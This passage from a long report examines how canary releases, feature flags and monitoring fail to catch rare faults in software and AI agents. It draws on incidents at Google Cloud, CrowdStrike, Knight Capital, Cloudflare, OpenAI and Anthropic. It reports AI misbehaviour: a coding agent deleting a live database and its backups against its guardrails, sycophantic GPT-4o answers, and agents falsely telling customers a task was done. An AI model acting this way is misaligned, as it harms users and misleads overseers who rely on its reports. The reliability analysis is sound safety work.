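For *k* = 5 this is about 1.45*t*, so a year without failures supports roughly another year and a half. If the fleet stayed the same size, it would support another five years.

The horizon falls most sharply when growth begins. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years in a restricted environment such as a mine, then adds ten a month. The horizon would have been ten years if the fleet had stayed at five, but with the new vehicles it falls to about ten months. If the company instead adds only three a month during the third year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

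Software use can grow far more abruptly, since a company can change a feature flag from 1% to 100% in minutes. An agent that would reach a horizon of 30,000 tasks in 15 days at 1% of traffic reaches it in 3.6 hours at full release. If engineers review failures once a day, the agent passes the horizon before their first review.

### What a new tool does to the old record

The calculation holds only if the chance of failure per task stays the same from one stage to the next. According to Bishop and colleagues, this requires that the system does not change, that people keep using it in the same way, and that future tasks have the same mix of characteristics as past ones. They warn, for example, against using a summer of driving to predict safety in winter. A heavy truck in a mine meets these conditions better than a self-driving car for the general public, which receives frequent updates and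 drives on roads that keep changing. An AI agent is usually more like the car, because its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year and its users keep finding new tasks for it.

The method that Li and colleagues developed for coding agents allows the mix of tasks to change between the test and later use, if the developer knows how it will change. If long tasks make up 10% of the test and will make up 30% of later use, each failure on a long task counts three times. This weight is the share of later use divided by the share of the test, so it cannot be calculated for types of task that the test never included.

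A new tool or permission creates such tasks. When an email agent with 6,000 clean drafts is first allowed to delete emails, it has no record of deletions. In the formula, past operation is zero, so *k* has no finite value, and the worst-case confidence that the coming deletions will be harmless is *P*, the company's confidence before it saw any deletions. The clean drafts may be a reason to choose a somewhat higher *P*, but how much higher is a matter of judgement and can't be calculated from the number of drafts.

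Even if the model stays the same, the old record may lose some of its value, including as evidence about drafting. Before the agent could delete messages, it could only report a full mailbox. Now it may delete old messages to make room while drafting a reply. Customers will probably also ask for different things once they learn that the agent can tidy up.

Bishop and colleagues offer a partial remedy for systems that change often. If the developer can show convincingly that a change does not reduce safety, the old version's failure-free operation can count as if it were the new version's, and any error will be pessimistic. This suits a change that only restricts the agent, such as a new rule that blocks emails to addresses outside the company. It suits repairs less well. Bishop and colleagues caution that attempts to fix a machine-learning system may raise and lower its failure rate without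 lasting improvement.

The argument is very hard to make for a new permission. Everything that could go wrong before still can, and the agent can now also delete mail. A company could limit the added risk, for example by moving deleted mail to a folder where customers can recover it for 30 days. It could then argue that the worst new outcome is no worse than a bad draft. That argument would depend on the folder's design, which engineers can test directly, and very little on the agent's clean record.

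### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of model runs needed for tight bounds on very rare failures as prohibitive. By the rule of three, even a simple upper bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. But engineers need not wait for rare failures to happen, because events short of failure also carry information, and so do the probabilities inside a model.

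Near misses are the simplest source. If a customer cancels an email because the agent chose the wrong recipient, no harm results, but the engineers learn that the agent makes this mistake. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy channels for reporting such events and a routine for turning them into new tests. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected public records of incidents with AI agents. Of the 336 incidents in which an agent built on generative AI had acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. If the rest were near misses, and the proportion were the same during a canary stage, counting near misses as well as harm would shorten the 15-day wait to about four days.

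That proportion comes from incidents that somebody chose to disclose, and it could be very different in ordinary use. The link between near misses and harm is also uncertain, which Bishop and colleagues call the major concern with such indicators in self-driving cars. An agent may have many near misses that customers easily catch, such as a wrong name in a greeting, and few of the kind that leads to harm.

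In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the probability *p* that a request produces the harmful behaviour, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce an acceptable answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. They can calculate *p* for a fixed harmful sentence from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, but for harmful behaviour in general they have to draw many answers and count the harmful ones.

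They then convert each *p* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect a regular pattern among the highest scores. If *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict how high the worst score will be among many more requests.

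Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many requests, the number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 should have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test that tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

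In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest likelihood among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% did, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Companies also need to know the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment will be harmful. When the harmful answer was a specific sentence, forecasts of this chance from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Forecasts with errors of that size can distinguish a remote risk from a likely one, but they can't distinguish 20 failures a day from 100.

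The method's limits matter more for agents than for chatbots. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Their tests of power-seeking and similar actions used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the safe answer to such a question may act differently with real tools.

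Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of request, because the line then describes only the ordinary requests. On real user messages marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models they tried. They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

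Another approach is to make failures more frequent on purpose. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then correct for the alteration, so a harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 answers, they can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, which would take 10 to 20 times as many answers from the original model. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely fails in the ways that the original does, a problem they call under-coverage.

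Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability for the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the next customer's version of the same request. Their experiments covered single answers from models without tools, so they don't show how well the method works for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

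To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, which was 21 times too low; the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, although the simulation was better for most of the rates that changed substantially. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

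For agents, they add simulated tools. A second language model generates plausible tool results, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier tool use. In a test on coding work by OpenAI employees, another model was used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A company could use the same technique to test how its email agent uses a simulated delete command before any customer's mail is at risk. This would provide some evidence about deletion, which the company can't get from 6,000 clean drafts. However, the simulated sessions would still start from old requests, written by people who knew that the agent could only draft.

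## The Google Cloud outage of June 2025: a staged rollout that never ran the faulty code

On 12 June 2025, a fault in one internal system disrupted Google's cloud services around the world for about three hours. Google (2025) listed more than 60 affected cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Docs and eight other office applications. Engineers had released the faulty code region by region two weeks earlier and had seen no problem with it.

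The fault was in Service Control, which checks every request a customer's program makes to a Google service. It confirms that the customer is authorized to make the request and has not used up its quota, the amount of use Google allows. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database of quota rules, or policies. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied any policy change to all regions almost instantly.

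Google explained the outage in an incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full. On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy change of that kind included some blank fields. The new code tried to read a missing value (a *null pointer* error) and didn't handle the error, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

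| Pacific time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The policy enters the database and reaches every region within seconds |
| 2 minutes later | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | An off switch for the new check is ready |
| 40 minutes | The off switch is in place everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
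| 12:48 | All regions but one have recovered |
| 13:49 | The last region, in Iowa, has recovered |

The engineers had built the off switch in advance, which is probably why they could stop the crashes within 40 minutes. Recovery took longer because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once in Iowa that they overloaded the policy database. The usual protection is to make each program wait a random, increasing time before retrying, but Service Control lacked this. Google posted its public notice late because its status page depended on the services that had failed. Some customers lost their own monitoring at the same time because it also ran on Google Cloud. A few products took much longer to recover, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) records the last recovery at 18:18.

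### Would a feature flag have caught it?

According to the incident report, the change had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. Google normally uses flags to turn on a function one region and one project at a time, starting with its own internal projects. A flag would have exposed this fault in staging, according to the report.

Whether a feature flag would have limited the outage depends on when the blank policy arrived. If the flag had been on in only one region, that region would have crashed and the others would have skipped the new code. But engineers might have turned the flag on everywhere during the two quiet weeks before 12 June, and the outage would then have been just as wide. A flag helps to find this kind of fault only if somebody also triggers the new function while few customers have it.

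Google promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also promised to copy policy data gradually, leaving time to check it. Gradual copying would have contained the outage even if the flag had already been on everywhere, because Service Control crashed as soon as it read the blank policy.

Another remedy is to let Service Control *fail open*, so that requests go through when a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since the worst result is usually that some customers briefly exceed their allowance. It would be a poor choice for an agent's permissions, because if the program that decides whether an agent may delete a record crashes, it is safer to block the deletion.

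### Counting runs instead of days

Time in production is evidence about a function only if the function runs. It seems the new quota check would always have failed on a blank field, but engineers had no chance to notice during its two weeks in production because the check never ran in that time.

The function also has to run under the relevant conditions. If someone had used the new check in May with a properly completed policy, it would presumably have worked, and the fault would have remained. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests during a trial, one request in 100,000 uses a new function, and one in 50 of those has a blank field. The number of runs that could reveal the fault is

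10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/50 = 2.

This is the number that belongs in the rule of three, and it is far too small to say anything useful.

Engineers seldom know beforehand which condition matters. If Google's engineers had thought of blank fields, they would probably have written code to handle them. But engineers can record which parts of a new program have run, and treat any part that hasn't run as untested, however long it has been installed. They can also run those parts deliberately with missing, empty or very large values.

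### CrowdStrike and the value of a small first group

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update to the software crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mistake in code the company had released that February.

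The software compares activity on a computer with patterns typical of an attack, and CrowdStrike frequently sends out new patterns without changing the program. In February it introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had wildcards in that field.

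One of the new patterns in July required a specific value in field 21. The program read past the end of its list of 20 values into invalid memory, which crashed Windows. A separate program that checks patterns before release had approved this one because it was written as if all 21 values would be available.

Several earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble, but none had used the 21st field. As in Google's case, the fault was dormant, so the clean record gave no evidence about it. The July update activated the fault on every computer with the affected software that received it. Each computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, which happens routinely. A canary release to a few dozen computers would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Even if only half the computers had crashed, the chance of 20 in a row surviving would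 have been about one in a million.

CrowdStrike now releases new patterns to successively larger groups and waits between them. Even a short canary stage would have been worth the delay in protecting customers against new attacks, because a fault this severe would have appeared quickly. The company also made the program check the length of its list, and it now tests every field with a specific value. These changes help with faults that a small group might not trigger.

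Google had released its code in stages but sent the policy that triggered the fault everywhere at once. A staged rollout can catch this kind of fault only if the small first group receives the trigger as well as the code. For an agent, the trigger could be a new instruction, a new data source or a changed permission, and a company can often introduce any of these without releasing new software.

### Knight Capital and the reused flag

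A feature flag is itself a change to a running system and can cause a failure. The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in this way on 1 August 2012. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme for small investors, which the New York Stock Exchange would start that day. Its engineers wrote new code for the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. To turn the new code on, they reused a flag that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't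 retest the function. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep buying or selling indefinitely.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, because the new trading programme had not begun and no orders were using the flag.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's computers had sent employees 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

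The rollback made the problem worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but incoming orders still carried the flag, and the restored old code responded to it by starting Power Peg on those servers as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A new flag would probably have prevented it too, because the eighth server would have had no function for it to start. Knight could also have sent a few test orders with the flag through each server, which would have been better evidence than several days of normal trading without the flag.

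### Off switches and instant settings

Off switches can contain dormant faults too. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, was gradually rolling out a security change on 5 December 2025 when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They turned the tool off with a switch that took effect on all servers within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that it had used this switch several times before, but never on the type of rule that ran the tool. Because of a bug that was many years old, the code skipped the rule as intended but then failed when it looked for the rule's results. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

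Each earlier use of the switch was evidence that it worked, but only for other types of rule. Because the setting applied everywhere at once, the first use of the switch on the new type was a test on the whole network.

This was Cloudflare's second such outage in three weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), the first lasted about two hours and ten minutes and also came from a setting sent worldwide almost instantly. By May 2026, Cloudflare had moved most internal settings, including flags like the one in December, to gradual release with automatic rollback. AI services have the same weakness. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in February 2026, a changed setting in a safety filter for all Gemini models activated code that failed on certain requests, disrupting the models for nearly two hours.

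An emergency off switch is harder to apply gradually, because the harm continues wherever the switch hasn't yet taken effect. Engineers can instead test the switch beforehand on a small group, under the conditions that would call for it. For an agent, this would include withdrawing a permission halfway through a task to see whether the agent stops or looks for another way to finish.

### An agent that deleted two records

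Suppose a company lets an agent manage and delete customer records. During a three-day trial, the agent completes 6,000 tasks and deletes two records, both correctly. The company could truthfully report that the agent had delete permission for 6,000 tasks without an incident.

However, the trial included only two deletions. An agent that gets each deletion wrong with probability *p* would get both right with probability (1 − *p*)², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only deletion error rates above about 78%.

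The 6,000 tasks don't improve on this, because even with no failures in the trial, there could be up to 100 bad failures a day at a full release of 200,000 daily tasks. At the rate seen in the trial, the agent would delete only about 67 records a day, so every deletion could be wrong and the total would still be below 100.

Samples this small are likely to be common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This limits the harm agents do, but it also means an ordinary trial will contain few of the actions that most need testing. To get the upper bound on the rate of wrong deletions down to about 1%, the company needs 300 deletions without an error. At the trial's rate of two in three days, that would take 450 days. The company could get them much sooner by having the agent work on copies of the records.

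The deletions also need to cover the conditions the agent will face. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated clean-up task, not an AI agent, that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. Its request for the list of blocks awaiting deletion left one value empty, so the server returned every block. The task removed about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it. Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove addresses, but not the task acting without a customer's request. Most customers were unaffected because the task worked through the blocks gradually, but engineers needed more than four hours after stopping it to restore the last blocks.

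If both deletions in the agent's trial followed a customer's explicit request, the company likewise has no evidence about deletions the agent decides on itself. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports such a case at the software company PocketOS. A coding agent had a problem with its login credentials during a routine task in a test environment, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. A trial in which the credentials always worked would not have shown how the agent responds when they fail.

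The company should therefore count deletions separately by who asked for them, how many records they covered and whether any information was missing. It could first let the agent delete single records on request, and require a person's approval for all other deletions until tests on copies have covered them. Cloudflare plans an automatic stop for deletions that are unusually fast or numerous. The same limit on an agent would reduce the damage from a condition nobody thought to test.

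## The GPT-4o update and degraded Claude answers: failures the metrics did not show

The faults at Google Cloud, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital became obvious soon after the faulty code ran, because computers crashed or money was lost. A chatbot or an agent can also fail by giving worse answers while everything appears to run normally. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on language models, points out that common monitoring tools count a web request as successful if the server sends back a proper response. Bad advice therefore counts as a success if it arrives without an error.

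OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of silent failures like this. In each case, the company's measurements looked acceptable until users complained.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the rollout was complete by Friday. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the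 episode.

The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

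OpenAI's usual checks before the release included offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users.

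Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told them that people in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, somebody had identified the fault before launch, but the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable results.

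The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI restored a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. If that version was the control in the A/B test, as seems likely, the test could only have measured how much flattery the update added. Google's canary comparisons have the same weakness, since a new version can pass by being no worse than a faulty old one.

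### Why users approved of the fault

A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer is useful, because it is flattering, or both. Suppose an update makes answers less useful, which lowers the approval rate by one percentage point, and also makes them more flattering, which raises it by three. The A/B test then shows a gain of two points. A larger test would measure that gain more precisely and make the company more confident in the wrong decision to release the update.

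Experiments support this explanation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two studies with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

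The same pattern appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Users who rated Claude's answers gave these conversations more thumbs-ups than average. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so severe cases would hardly affect a service-wide average even if users disliked them.

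OpenAI had also used user approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a test, even if its answers haven't improved. The A/B result was therefore weaker evidence than a result on a measure not used in training would have been.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' opinions. For some updates, it planned an opt-in alpha phase in which users try the model and comment before release. These changes make it easier to stop a release on a person's judgement. They will presumably also delay some harmless releases, because experts can mistakenly think something is wrong.

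### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In 2025, three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded their answers, though the models had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, give most of the dates below.

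| Bug | What went wrong | When | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | 5 August to 4 September | A small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model produced text | From 25 August, until 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Some requests to these three models |
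| Compiler bug | A fault in the software that translates code for TPU chips interfered with the choice of words | Almost two weeks, from about 26 August | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 |

The compiler bug, which had been dormant, affected a step called *approximate top-k*. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and this step quickly finds the most probable ones so that the system can choose among them. When the step goes wrong, the model may write a less suitable word even though it calculated the probabilities correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the symptoms of the corrupted output as odd characters and broken code.

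The routing error affected few requests for over three weeks. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and this sent many more requests to the wrong ones. An engineer testing such a change would normally watch response times and failed requests, but these may not get worse when a request reaches the wrong server. The bug's limited effect before 29 August had depended on a traffic pattern that another team could change without knowing about the bug.

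Anthropic used benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups to check its releases. A short calculation shows why these could miss a fault of this size. Suppose 1% of requests go to the wrong servers, and an answer from there is ten percentage points less likely to be correct. A benchmark that passes through the same routing would then fall by

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points.

On a 1,000-question benchmark with a normal score of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 1.3 points between runs. The benchmark would need about 640,000 questions for a 0.1-point drop to be twice the chance variation. Even at the peak of 16%, the expected drop is 1.6 points. A benchmark run directly on correctly configured servers would show no drop.

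Spot checks can also miss the routing error. If it affects 1% of requests, an engineer who tries 20 separate requests has an 18% chance of encountering it, and may then see only a slightly poor answer, which Claude also gives when routing works correctly. A canary comparison can miss the error too, because both groups depend on the same routing, and if requests from both are misrouted, the quality of both falls.

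Anthropic's routing was also *sticky*, meaning that a conversation's later requests tended to go to the same kind of server as its earlier ones. Suppose each conversation has 20 requests and 1% of all requests are misrouted. If the system routes each request at random, about 18% of conversations contain a degraded answer, usually just one. If routing is completely sticky, only 1% of conversations are affected, but all 20 answers in them are degraded. Average quality is the same either way, so a minor nuisance for many people and a serious problem for a few can't be told apart on a chart of the average. Sticky routing also reduces the evidence from a canary stage, because 10,000 requests in 500 conversations amount to only 500 trials of the routing.

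By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers online. Because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different systems, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about a month after the routing error began. It later credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the bugs, and promised more sensitive quality tests, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company was relying on quality tests where ordinary software tests would work better. That seems right for the compiler bug, since engineers can check exactly whether a program has found the most probable tokens. The routing error is also easier to find by counting requests sent to the wrong servers than by grading answers.

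### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before answering) from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later.

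On 26 March, Anthropic's engineers made a change to save money on sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and the engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the change.

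On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests. Two models scored 3% lower on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Complaints had started in early March, but at first they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. A control group would have helped. If an agent normally completes half its tasks, engineers need about 4,400 graded tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. A popular coding agent does that many tasks very quickly, but grading them is hard because a user who gives up and fixes the code by hand leaves no clear sign of failure.

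Some evidence was available without grading answers. Anthropic believes that the deletion bug also caused cache misses, and that these used up customers' allowances faster than expected. Engineers could have compared cache misses in resumed sessions before and after the change. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but during a canary stage a company can automatically count the behaviour that Laurenzo measured.

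Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to remove lines one at a time to see what each does. More of its staff will use the same version as the public. Changes that might trade intelligence for another benefit will go through gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which engineers leave a change running and watch it before going further. A soak period would help catch the deletion bug only if someone looked separately at sessions that had been idle for an hour, because the others would look fine.

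### A bank's support agents at 1% of traffic

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, first releases new versions of its customer-support agents to between 1% and 5% of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these agents. The main example handles questions about bank cards that haven't arrived. It can look up a customer's details, check a delivery and order a replacement.

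Nubank watches four measures during a rollout. The *transactional net promoter score* (tNPS) comes from a survey immediately after the conversation that asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. The *self-service rate* is the share of requests resolved without a human. The escalation rate counts transfers to human staff, and the error rate covers technical failures. The A/B tests gave these results, in percentage points:

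| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in tNPS | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |

These are large gains, and most customers probably did get better help. But the card-delivery comparison started from a low base. The old version could only search help articles and transfer people to staff, so it gives no baseline for mistakes such as sending a card to the wrong address.

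The four measures would quickly reveal an agent that breaks down, annoys customers or transfers too many of them, but they are much less likely to reveal a false report of success. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a new card is on its way but never places the order. The customer, satisfied, gives a high score. Nubank counts the request as resolved without a human, and there is no transfer or error to record. All four measures look good, and the customer discovers the failure a week or two later. Gupta and colleagues instruct their agents to confirm an action only after explicit success, which should make false reports rarer, but the measures would not show whether the agents follow this instruction.

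Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise an agent's tNPS by transferring difficult cases and frustrated customers to humans, which lowers the self-service rate. Tracking both measures guards against this, but not against false confirmations, which raise both.

Nubank also uses language models as judges to grade conversations on specific points. On four tests, the judges agreed with the majority view of three human analysts in 73% to 89% of cases. The 89% figure comes from only about 27 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 98%. Different judge models came to agree closely with one another after Nubank improved their instructions, but they could still be making the same mistakes.

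Judges about this accurate are useful for comparing versions on common faults but much less useful for rare ones. The judge that looks for failures in ordering replacement cards is 82% accurate. Suppose it is equally accurate on conversations with and without such a failure, and that 1% of conversations contain one. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 82 of the 100 with a failure and 1,782 of the 9,900 without one. If a new version doubled the failure rate to 2%, the share of conversations flagged would rise only from 18.6% to 19.3%. Chance variation would easily hide that difference in a canary stage with 2,000 conversations.

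False reports of success are common enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using models that were current around the start of 2026. In 45% to 48% of failed conversations in the airline and retail tasks, the agent wrongly told the customer that it had finished the job. That is about one in ten of all conversations in those tasks. The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a version of Qwen3, so Nubank's rate could be far lower, but its four measures would not be enough to show whether it is.

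### Reading a sample of the output

People can find silent failures by reading what an agent produced. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal-assistant system with 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, whose operator still found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as a user would. In one of them, error messages leaked into the material for a daily digest, and the language model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. No status code would have revealed that the crisis was invented. This was a single system with one operator, and the incidents were by definition ones that its tests had missed, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about other systems.

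Finding rare failures by reading conversations takes a lot of time. By the rule of three, a company must read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of coming across a failure that occurs once in 1,000. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours of work. The reader must also recognise the failure, which is difficult when a false claim, such as one about a card order, looks exactly like a true one.

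Automatic judges are cheaper, but the same signs that mislead customers can mislead them. Advani asked five language models to judge from the conversations whether the agent had completed the task. Given a false success and a real one, the best model rated the false one more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages tended to sway the judges, much as flattery had swayed ChatGPT's users. Nubank's judges did better, probably because they answered narrower questions and their instructions had been refined with examples labelled by analysts.

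A simple program that looked for telltale words and phrases did better than Advani's judges. The 10% of conversations it flagged as most suspicious for human review included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations were false alarms. The program's accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. A company would need 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome to adapt it to a new kind of work.

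### Checking claims against the end state

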